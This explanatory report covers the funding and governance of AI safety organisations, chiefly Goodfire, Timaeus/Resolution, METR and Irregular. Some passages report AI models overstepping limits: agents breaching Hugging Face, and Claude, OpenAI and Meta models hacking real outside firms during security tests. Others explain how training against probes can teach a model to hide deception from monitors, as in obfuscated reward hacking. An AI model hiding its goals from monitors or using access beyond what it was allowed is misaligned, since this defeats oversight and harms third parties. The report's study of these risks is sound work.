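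Goodfire was also using interpretability for science. The Arc Institute, a biology nonprofit, had trained a model called Evo 2 on DNA from a wide range of organisms. Goodfire's researchers found features in Evo 2 that matched known parts of the genome, such as the boundaries between DNA that codes for proteins and DNA that does not. This suggested that a model might also contain features for things biologists had not yet discovered. In January 2026 Goodfire announced what it described as a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease, which its researchers found by studying a model built by the company Prima Mente.

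By the time of its Series B announcement, Goodfire's main product had become a "model design environment," a platform that its staff use for research and that selected customers use alongside them. The announcement doesn't mention Ember. The platform is meant for shaping and monitoring models and for extracting scientific knowledge from them. Goodfire names Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners and offers to build custom models for a few more.

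Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's is the clearest candidate for agenda drift. It could do a lot of good, but a new diagnostic marker does not make an AI system less dangerous. Hobbhahn had warned about profitable customers whose needs have little to do with the largest risks. McGrath answers that this work and AI safety work need the same tools. Goodfire is building AI agents to explore scientific models, and he expects them to become a strong means of inspecting language models too. His argument is plausible for the basic methods but less convincing for the work needed to turn a result into something a hospital can use.

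Goodfire has also kept doing research directly relevant to safety. Ai2, a nonprofit AI laboratory that publishes its models along with their training data and methods, describes one project in which Goodfire's researchers predicted how training would change a model's behavior before running the full training. When a model became less safe after training, they traced the problem to individual examples in the data and tested ways to correct it.

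### What "intentional design" means

The most disputed part of Goodfire's agenda is "intentional design," which uses interpretability to control what a model learns during training. McGrath explained the idea in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published the same day as the Series B announcement. He thinks developers currently work by guesswork, training a model, testing it, adjusting the data and trying again without seeing what the model learned from any particular example.

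One of his examples is a text in which a model solves simple math problems while talking like a pirate. A developer may want a model to learn the math, but training on many such texts will also teach it to talk like a pirate.

During training, a calculation called backpropagation works out how the model should change to make the desired text more likely. The result is the gradient, which can be thought of as an arrow showing the direction of the change. Goodfire's researchers break this arrow down using the features they have already found. For each feature, they calculate:

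effect on a feature = average over all tokens of [feature's activity × (feature's direction · gradient)]

The dot stands for the inner product, a number that is large when two arrows point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. A feature gets a high score if it is active in the text and the gradient points in its direction. In the example, features for math and pirate speech score highly, but so do some unintended ones, such as features for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So."

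Each feature has a label in ordinary English, which another AI system writes. If a user complains about the pirate talk, software can match the complaint to the pirate features and leave that part of the lesson out. McGrath hopes that a language model with a written set of principles will eventually make such choices for every training example. He calls this "giving gradient descent a choice." (Gradient descent is the usual name for training by following the gradient.)

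The hard part is keeping the model from learning something in its training data. McGrath says the obvious method, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. He therefore wants methods that do not "fight" backpropagation. He says such methods exist and mentions several lines of research that inspired them, but his essay doesn't describe the one Goodfire uses.

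Intentional design would be useful for safety if it worked. Models can learn unexpected lessons from apparently narrow training data. McGrath cites research on emergent misalignment, in which such training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Developers now try to anticipate these effects and dilute them with more varied data. Goodfire's method would let them see an unwanted lesson before the model absorbed it. McGrath says Goodfire's techniques mostly handle simple behaviors and small parts of a network for now.

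### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first large demonstration, which aimed to reduce a language model's hallucinations (false claims that sound true), used a different method. The researchers started with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a particular behavior is occurring. They then used its output as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model scored better when the probe detected fewer hallucinations.

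They ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which training did not change. The model in training could therefore improve its score only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own internal activity.

Goodfire says this cut hallucinations by half. According to McGrath, the method kept working through billions of tokens of training. He was surprised that the probe could still detect hallucinations when the researchers ran it on the newly trained model. This suggests that the model had not learned to hide them from that probe.

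These are the company's own results, and hallucination is a fairly easy test. Researchers can check many false claims against known facts, so they have a way to tell whether the model improved or only learned to evade the probe. Safety researchers most want interpretability to catch behavior such as a model concealing its goals, and it would be much harder to check whether a model had stopped doing that.

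### Could training teach a model to hide?

Suppose developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects deception. The model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by deceiving people in a way the probe misses, and nothing in the training process favors honesty. If it learns the second, the developers still have a deceptive model, but their probe no longer detects the deception. Some safety researchers call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique."

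There is good evidence that models can learn to evade a monitor. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Balsam and McGrath, cites OpenAI's research on "obfuscated reward hacking" as a reason for concern. In that research, a model was penalized when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and it learned to keep cheating without writing the plan down. The result doesn't transfer directly to Goodfire's probe, because OpenAI's monitor read text instead of internal activity, but a model trained against the probe has the same incentive to evade it.

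McGrath accepts much of this. He writes that simple versions of training against a probe "do suffer from exactly this problem," and his pirate example is another case of evasion. The disagreement is over whether better methods can prevent evasion. As evidence that they can, he cites some fairly simple changes, including the frozen copy, that have held up so far under heavy training.

Critics doubt that this will last, and one forum reader compared the proposal to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. The frozen copy blocks one route to a false reward, but a model could still find wording that the probe wrongly accepts. Breaking the gradient into features has a related weakness, because researchers can label only the features they have found and understood. If they block a bad lesson in those features, training may push it into the rest of the network, where nobody can read it.

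One researcher made a more sympathetic argument, based on human compassion. People feel good when they believe a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away, so the brain appears to reward a particular kind of thought. People do not usually learn to cheat this system, and compassion does not disappear with age. If this works in brains, some ways of rewarding a model's internal states might be safe too. The researcher was not defending Goodfire, however, and thought that other ways of rewarding those states would make the problem worse.

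Amodei has suggested keeping interpretability out of training so that it can serve as an independent final test. McGrath agrees that using the same tools in training would weaken the test, and he proposes using different tools for each stage. During training, where the tools have to run constantly, developers would use methods that need little compute. They would save slower, more powerful methods for a thorough inspection before release.

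He also sees a limit to this plan, because the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and a model that learned to evade one might evade others. He is more hopeful about tools that can detect a wider range of internal patterns, such as AI models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. But he is optimistic about the plan mostly because he expects AI agents to become strong at interpretability work. He describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before being used on a leading model. Balsam and McGrath both accepted in the interview that the techniques were immature and probably unsuitable for such models at present.

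On present evidence, the critics have the stronger case, at least for the most capable systems. Evasion has occurred with straightforward methods, while the encouraging results come from Goodfire's own experiments on easier problems. Those results are a reason to study the technique on small models, which even some critics support, but they give developers little reason to rely on it.

### Who would pay for it?

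After the Series B, the argument on LessWrong turned to Goodfire's business. One critic said the lab's entire value proposition was to use interpretability to measure misalignment and then train against that measurement. He expected this to make interpretability harder for everyone and thought the leading AI companies would be the obvious customers.

McGrath replied that he would support using the technique in a risky situation, such as training a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time), only after someone had found a strong solution to the testing problem. He also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. The critic welcomed both statements but asked whether Goodfire would refuse to serve the leading companies, since they had openly said they were trying to build such systems.

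McGrath thought it "highly unlikely" that these companies would become his main customers, for commercial reasons. There are only a few of them, and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. At that price, a company would have every reason to develop the technology itself. Goodfire also could hardly integrate its methods into a customer's training system without revealing how they worked.

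He would not promise to turn these companies away, though. Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which he considered almost certainly harmless. If Goodfire found a training method that met a high standard of safety, it would also want the method used where it mattered most.

The critic was still puzzled about what Goodfire's investors expected. He thought most of the money in AI was in frontier models, and he asked who else would pay for a better way to train one. Another participant suggested that intentional design was only one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits, and McGrath confirmed this. The critic remained doubtful because of Goodfire's marketing and what people who knew the company had told him.

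Both accounts have some merit. Goodfire's announced customers in biology and medicine are real, and none of them needs a frontier language model. But Goodfire also promised "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers" in its Series A announcement, so investors had reason to expect some business from those developers.

The critic also said that Goodfire had asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which stop employees from criticizing an employer, and that some of these agreements were secret. McGrath declined to go into detail but said that the company's default paperwork no longer included them. The agreements matter because outsiders depend partly on employees feeling free to say whether commercial pressure is changing the research.

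The critic thought the most likely way for Goodfire to end up working on frontier models was for a frontier company to buy it, and that prediction soon looked right.

### OpenAI's approach

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's staff spent part of the summer trying to understand why their models had caused this and other security breaches. During this period, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times, according to a November 2026 article in The Information, *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*.

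The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. Cammarata had praised Goodfire when it announced its seed round, and he later joined the company.

In *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 summarizes reporting that a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. The two sides did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's leaders thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

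That reason is hard to reconcile with McGrath's earlier comments, if the account is accurate. In February he considered the largest developers poor customers, but by the summer sales to AI developers were apparently part of the case for refusing $5 billion. The developers in question may include smaller companies, or Goodfire may have changed its mind once OpenAI showed how much it was willing to pay. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks.

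On November 16, 2026, the two companies announced a more limited arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, along with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, as outside organizations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire said in its own statement that its researchers will use "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems" to monitor training runs, correct unwanted behavior and improve alignment.

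Goodfire's role is different from a normal evaluator's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work progresses. Thezvi thought this looked much like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. The companies have not disclosed whether OpenAI is paying Goodfire, or how much.

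Apollo Research's terms are more specific. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly how its access was limited. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and asked what "deep access" meant.

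Other critics focused on the program as a whole. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access." Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

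The agreement also makes the dispute over intentional design more relevant to frontier models. OpenAI describes Goodfire's task as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment." This could mean only watching a training run and reporting problems, which goes a step beyond the monitoring of finished models that McGrath had said Goodfire might sell. It could also mean using interpretability to change what a model learns, which he had said he would support only once the testing problem was solved.

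### What a sale would have meant

A $5 billion sale would have returned about $540 million to $600 million to the Series B investors, who had put in $150 million within the previous year. The seed investors would have done far better. Their stake is undisclosed, but if they bought 18 percent for their $7 million and had the median dilution in the next two rounds, they would have owned about 13 percent, worth $650 million. The $100 million fund in the earlier example needed one company to sell for $920 million to repay its backers. A $5 billion sale would have repaid them more than five times over.

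Goodfire still turned it down. A venture fund that depends on a few enormous successes may prefer to keep its shares in a company that could become one, rather than sell quickly. It is unclear how much say Goodfire's investors had in the decision. Having refused $5 billion, Goodfire's leaders now have to build a company worth substantially more, and its existing scientific customers may not be enough to get there.

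A sale would also have given OpenAI control of the research. OpenAI could have kept the best methods for itself, stopped Goodfire from working with competitors and decided which results to publish. It would have owned one of the groups it now presents as an outside assessor. Goodfire's status as a public benefit corporation would have offered only modest protection, because its directors could have argued that its tools would do the most good inside a leading AI company. They might have been right, since interpretability research can't make frontier models safer unless the people who train those models use it.

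A nonprofit would have faced a different decision because nobody could have made hundreds of millions of dollars by selling it. OpenAI could still have tried to hire its researchers one by one.

Goodfire still has conflicts of interest as an independent company. It is assessing OpenAI while Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, owns a small part of Goodfire. Goodfire also hopes to sell to AI developers, and a harsh public report on one could put off the rest. OpenAI recently considered buying Goodfire and could make another offer, which gives Goodfire's owners a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

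## Timaeus: interpretability research started on small grants

Timaeus was a nonprofit that studied how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel began planning it in June 2023, a year before Goodfire's founders started their company. Hoogland had co-founded a health technology startup and van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of a trading firm, but Timaeus's research would have been very hard to sell. The founders paid for it with grants until 2026, when Timaeus merged into Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's record grant.

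### A theory without customers

The research agenda came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne. Interpretability researchers usually examine a network that has finished training. Murfet wanted to study networks as they trained, much as biologists study developing embryos, and to look for phase transitions, the points at which a network reorganizes what it has learned. He and the founders hoped researchers could eventually use this approach, called developmental interpretability, to detect dangerous abilities or goals while they were still forming.

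Timaeus's research is based on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until its errors are small. An enormous number of weight settings can work equally well in a neural network, whereas a simple statistical model has only one best setting. Singular learning theory describes how this affects what the network learns. Its main quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how sensitive the network's behavior is to small changes in the weights. The coefficient is low when many changes make no difference, which means the network has found a simple solution, and high when the solution is complex. If it changes a lot during training, new structure may be forming even when the error rate barely moves.

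In 2023 nobody had an obvious reason to pay for this research. The early experiments used tiny networks, including a language model with 3 million weights when commercial models had billions. Success would show that the theory applied to neural networks, but it would not help a business learn why its chatbot had misbehaved. The team also gave away the software it wrote. When Timaeus announced its launch that October, its founders admitted that nobody knew how common phase transitions were or whether studying them would help with alignment.

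### The first $600,000

In his first application on Manifund, Hoogland proposed six months of research to test whether the approach was viable. He had no other funding yet, but had applied to SFF and to Lightspeed Grants, another program funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn.

Hoogland (2026) lists eight donations for the project totaling $144,650, including one of $100,000. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) credits four regrantors, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger had supervised Hoogland in a research training program and was advising Timaeus, so he could judge the founder from experience before the organization had any results.

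The money came to about $24,000 a month for a core team of four, or $6,000 each before any computing bills. Murfet still had his university post, and his research group did much of the work. Timaeus's budgets therefore understate what the early research cost.

Later in 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $426,000 for Timaeus's general support, on top of $29,400 from Lightspeed. This brought Timaeus's total for the year to about $600,000. Lightspeed also recommended $50,900 for separate work on developmental interpretability by Liam Carroll, a Timaeus collaborator.

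In February 2024, Timaeus had six people and enough money to last until October. Its leaders said they were paying "well below standard rates" for AI safety research. The staff accepted this because they believed in the mission, but the leaders expected to lose excellent researchers in the long run because of the low pay.

### Asking for $670,000

By mid-2024 Timaeus had raised $800,000 and had six months of runway left. Its leaders applied to Manifund again. In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, they requested $670,000 for eight months of work and divided it into three parts:

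- $100,000 to finish projects that already had some funding
- $410,000 for projects that had none
- $160,000 to work faster, with two more research assistants and more computing power

About three-quarters of the budget was for staff. It also included $55,000 for computing, $30,000 for travel and retreats, and $85,000 for the fiscal sponsor's fees and a reserve.

Donors gave $80,680, which was 12 percent of the request and less than the first part alone. The money would have lasted just under a month at the proposed rate of spending.

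Adam Gleave, of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, was one of the backers Hoogland thanked. Gleave praised the team's record but said he did not understand singular learning theory well enough to judge whether the approach would work. He was somewhat skeptical because other elegant theories of neural networks had explained little in practice. If this one proved a dead end, he expected Timaeus to recognize it and move to something better. He also disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office. Venture investors also often back a team more than its first idea, but they would have asked who would buy the results.

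Larger funders solved Timaeus's immediate funding problem. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totaling $1,557,000 in January 2025, made on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) lists a further $2 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Timaeus began 2025 with eight people and around $2.5 million for the year. It advertised research and engineering jobs at $70,000 to $140,000.

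| Source | Date | Amount | Approximate runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | August 2023 | $144,650 | 6 months |
| SFF and Lightspeed | Late 2023 | $455,400 | 8 months |
| LTFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | By mid-2024 | About $200,000 | 3 months |
| Manifund | From mid-2024 | $80,680 | 1 month |
| Coefficient Giving | January 2025 | $1,557,000 | 7 months |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $2 million | 10 months |

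These are rough estimates. The first is the planned length of the project, and the next two come from the dates when Timaeus's leaders expected to run out of money. The $200,000 is the $800,000 minus the earlier grants. The last two rows are based on the assumption that Timaeus spent its 2025 budget evenly, at about $208,000 a month. The table leaves out later grants from SFF and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, because Hoogland gives no amounts for them.

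The dates in Timaeus's funding history suggest that it rarely stopped fundraising for long, though its reports do not estimate how much staff time this took. In its first year, Timaeus never reported more than about eight months of runway, and an SFF round alone can take that long. At least seven grantmakers funded part of its work over three years. Manifund's staff say nonprofit fundraising is "a slog" because of "funder chicken," in which each donor waits for another to pay first. The small response to the $670,000 request fits this description, though donors may instead have doubted the projects.

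### What the money produced

The first six-month project supported a weaker version of the original idea, though Hoogland called it "a major success." In a very small artificial network, the researchers found phase transitions that matched the theory. In the 3-million-weight language model, they found distinct stages of learning, some of which didn't show up in the error rate. The changes between stages were not necessarily sudden, so the researchers began calling them "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions. They had mostly finished the first two papers before the October launch, so Timaeus's funders deserve only part of the credit.

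A later experiment tested the theory's account of the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The researchers trained small networks on sets of simple prediction problems, varying the number of problems in the set. The networks memorized the problems when there were few and learned a general method when there were very many. For numbers in between, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorizing. Memorizing is more accurate on the training problems but requires a more complex solution, and the complexity grows with the number of problems until it outweighs the gain in accuracy.

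By early 2025, Timaeus's staff could estimate the learning coefficient in models with billions of weights. This answered the practical objection that the method might need far too much computing power at that size. But Timaeus's leaders cautioned that this did not prove the work would make AI safer. In 2026 Resolution's founders, who include Hoogland and Murfet, wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of frontier models.

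The projects in the $670,000 application had mixed results. The team never built its proposed detector for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), although other researchers later succeeded with a closely related method. The team also skipped a project on jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. A third project, on new kinds of tests for AI models, went unpublished, but some of its ideas were used in a paper that AISI funded. The fourth, on why safety training sometimes hides bad behavior instead of removing it, led to a position paper and further experiments. Hoogland attributes the changes to the funding shortfall and to priorities that emerged during the research.

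### Did grantmakers change the research?

Timaeus's stated priorities became more practical during 2024. In February its leaders planned to spend most of their effort on finding structure in networks automatically, and they described two theoretical programs that would take years. A few months later they asked for money to work on "immediate, real-world safety concerns" such as backdoors and jailbreaks.

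The founders had wanted to move in this direction from the start, though the change could look like an attempt to please donors. In their launch announcement, they promised "understanding-based evals," tests that examine how a model reaches an answer as well as whether the answer is right. In the February report, they said they were impatient to apply their ideas to alignment.

Funders had a clearer effect on which projects went ahead. When Timaeus raised less than it requested on Manifund, it went straight to the testing project, on which AISI was a partner. The project aimed to tell whether a model had memorized a test or learned to solve it. Timaeus and AISI also studied how far a model can be compressed, because a smaller file is easier to steal. Answers to both questions are useful to AISI, a government institute that tests AI models. Timaeus's leaders said that near-term work would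 let them check their methods on real systems and build credibility, and that they remained focused on extreme risks.

Timaeus's agenda drifted little. A shortage of grants delayed or ended some safety projects, but it did not lead Timaeus to take on work as far from its mission as Conjecture's transcription app was from Conjecture's.

### The merger into Resolution

In June 2026, Timaeus and researchers from AISI's alignment team formed a nonprofit called Sequent, as Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026). They soon renamed it Resolution. Four of its seven founders came from Timaeus. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

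Resolution's $160 million grant consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is the only funder for now. At the $220,000 a year per person used in earlier examples, $108 million would pay 80 people for about six years. It will probably last a much shorter time, because Resolution plans to pay well above nonprofit rates and to use AI heavily to automate research.

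The merger changed the agenda more than any earlier grant had. Singular learning theory is now one of several approaches, and Resolution's founders say it cannot provide "the full picture" alone. They expect different branches of alignment theory to fill one another's gaps, and they have promised research directors substantial autonomy under Geoffrey Irving. They also say, "more crassly," that a large organization is an easier target for funding than several small ones, so grantmakers may have influenced the decision to merge without asking for it.

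Some researchers who later joined Resolution had doubts about its plans. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, one of them describes worrying that work on automating alignment research might also make AI systems more capable. The new team does not want people to take its arrival as an endorsement of everything Resolution does.

Manifund's staff treat the merger as a venture-style success. They credit Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divide this by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, Manifund's original funding of about $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had given away in total.

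The comparison is weak. A shareholder's stake has a price because someone will pay for it, while Resolution's grant is money that researchers have yet to spend. The grant shows that Coefficient Giving has confidence in the team, but not that the research is worth $160 million. The 20 percent is also a guess. Hoogland's more modest claim, that Manifund's money let the team "start months earlier", is easier to believe, since SFF and Lightspeed were already considering his applications and later gave three times as much.

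Two months after planning began, Timaeus had $144,650. At the same age, Goodfire had announced a $7 million seed round. After 20 months, Timaeus had raised roughly $3.3 million and Goodfire $207 million. Resolution's grant has closed much of this gap, but Timaeus's founders waited three years for it and share it with another team.

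## METR and Irregular: two ways to fund independent model testing

Timaeus's founders had nobody to sell their research to, but evaluators can have customers from the start because the companies that build the most advanced models want to know what they can do before releasing them. METR (pronounced "meter") tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers without taking payment. Irregular tests models from some of the same companies for a fee, and in 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million from investors.

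The work of METR and Irregular only partly overlaps. METR mostly studies AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to find out how much they can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Irregular specializes in security, testing how well models can attack computer systems and how well they resist attacks themselves.

### METR's donors

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR's *Updates*, an index of its posts, calls the time at ARC an "incubation period." The team could start testing models before it had its own nonprofit, much as a project with a fiscal sponsor can.

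The first large donation came ten months after the separation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to develop and use tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, near the top of the range that Coefficient Giving now sets for seed grants. The Audacious Project, based at the conference organization TED, brings donors together to fund large projects.

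SFF awarded METR $548,000 in 2025, of which $120,000 was certain and $428,000 was a matching pledge, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*.

In November 2025, METR (2025) told donors that each of its three main lines of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could use about $5 million in 2026. By mid-August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, over four times its share of the Audacious money. METR has not disclosed its 2026 spending. At $15 million a year, the total for the three lines of work, the new money would last nearly five years. But METR has taken on more work since making that estimate, and donors may pay their commitments over several years.

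METR needs large sums partly because it competes for staff with the companies it tests. Beth Barnes, who has led its research, wrote that fundraising somewhat limits its recruiting because pay at AI companies has risen so fast.

The donors METR names include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. Coefficient Giving is not on the list, though METR says it has many other supporters. METR also has published rules about money:

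- It takes no payment for assessing a company and has not accepted funding from AI companies.
- It does accept free access to models and "significant free tokens" from them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.
- It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction.
- It accepts government money, including support from AISI and a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

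The rule about employees used to be looser. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to their donations as long as they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. She cited both these donations and the free model access as examples of METR's conflicting incentives. METR has since stopped taking the donations but still accepts the free access. METR's *Why donate?* says that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. The ban will probably cost METR more over time, because grantmakers expect AI company employees to be one of the largest new sources of donations.

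The value of the free tokens is undisclosed. METR could replace many of them with donated money, since anyone can pay to use a released model. But donors can't buy METR access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records, which only the developer can provide.

### Irregular's investors and customers

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. Forbes Ukraine's *Як стартап Irregular з оцінкою $450 млн тестує ChatGPT і GPT-5* traces the company to a debating club at Tel Aviv University. Irregular began working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023, and OpenAI later hired it to test models before release.

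Irregular tests AI models in simulated computer networks. In one exercise, a model tries to find and steal confidential data from a fictional organization. CTech describes others, ranging from getting past antivirus software to running an attack without human help. The results help a developer decide what safeguards a model needs. Irregular also builds defensive systems and security tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025).

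When Irregular announced its funding on September 17, 2025, it said it already had "millions in annual revenue" (Irregular, 2025). Its founders could show investors that some of the best-known AI companies were already paying them. Conjecture, by contrast, raised its money before looking for a product.

The $80 million combined seed and Series A funding, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Irregular, though news reports often described it as a single round. CTech reports that Sequoia Capital invested $30 million first, and a few weeks later Sequoia, Redpoint Ventures, Swish Ventures and several angel investors put in about $50 million more. The angels included Assaf Rappaport, the chief executive of the security company Wiz.

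| | METR | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | Venture-backed company |
| First large funding | About $17 million from the Audacious Project, 2024 | $30 million from Sequoia, 2025 |
| Later large funding | About $71 million in commitments, 2026 | About $50 million from several investors, 2025 |
| Income from AI developers | None, but free access and tokens | "Millions" a year |
| What funders own | Nothing | An undisclosed share of the company |

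Irregular's $30 million was about seven times the 2026 median for a seed round in Walker's figures, but donors have committed a similar total to METR.

*Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) cites an unnamed source close to the deal who said the funding valued Irregular at $450 million. Even if "millions" in annual revenue meant $9 million, the valuation would be 50 times that. Testing models for a few frontier developers probably couldn't justify the price, so the investors must expect Irregular to find a much larger market. Lahav told Brandom that economic activity would increasingly involve people interacting with AI systems and AI systems interacting with each other, and that this would break existing security in many places. If he is right, nearly every large business might need what Irregular sells.

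This could lead Irregular toward ordinary corporate security, which pays well but is less connected to catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2026, it was still doing its original work, testing new models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

### Conflicts of interest

A developer that pays for security tests usually wants honest results, at least in private. It would much rather learn from a contractor than from a victim that its model can break into corporate networks. A conflict of interest arises when a bad result would delay a release or embarrass the company in public. A paid evaluator that stands by such a result can lose the contract, and customers are hard to replace because few companies build frontier models.

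Venture funding has mixed effects on this problem. With $80 million raised, Irregular could probably survive losing a large customer, which a small consultancy that depends on fees might not. But its investors need rapid growth, and its famous customers help it attract others, so the investors would have good reason to worry if it had a dispute with one. No public evidence shows that either consideration has affected a test result.

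METR has no developer fees to lose, but a developer could stop giving it early access to models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules to protect the evaluators. In earlier years, METR's arrangements with the major developers were informal, and its staff warned people not to assume that it had official oversight of them and would raise the alarm if it saw something dangerous.

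There is some evidence that METR criticizes companies anyway. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which the reviewers thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. They also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

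Anthropic had shown the reviewers five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and had answered more than two dozen questions, according to the full text of METR's review. Five months later Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. But Anthropic had by then publicly promised to host evaluators, and turning away the best-known one would have looked bad. Outsiders also cannot know whether METR has softened other criticisms to protect its access.

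Donors can create a bias in the other direction. Many of METR's donors presumably give because they worry about AI, and alarming results may attract more donations than reassuring ones. METR has many donors, which makes it difficult for any one of them to demand a particular answer, but they may share the same concern. Still, METR does publish results that make AI look less impressive, such as an experiment in which experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

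METR also keeps some relevant information private. Its confidentiality policy has six levels, from public to restricted even among its own staff, and covers its funding and relationships with AI companies as well as technical secrets (METR, 2026). When it assesses a company, METR promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove, but readers have to trust it to keep that promise.

### Tests that reached real companies

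Irregular's work became much better known in the summer of 2026, when three of its customers disclosed accidents during its tests. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The models had internet access that they were not supposed to have.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the models used mostly basic techniques and treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape.

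OpenAI disclosed a similar case on August 4. An invented target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one. The next day Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside company's service. According to reporting summarized in Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*, the model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it altered something inside the outside company's systems.

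Meta and Anthropic described the cause differently. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular," while Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular said the Meta case involved the same problem with the test environment as Anthropic's. It added that no model had broken out of a secure environment or done anything sophisticated, and that it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely.

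Irregular would not say whether other customers had been affected. A spokesperson said that an investigation was continuing and that there were "no current open issues," but did not explain whether this meant Irregular had fixed the faulty setup or there were no more incidents to disclose (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

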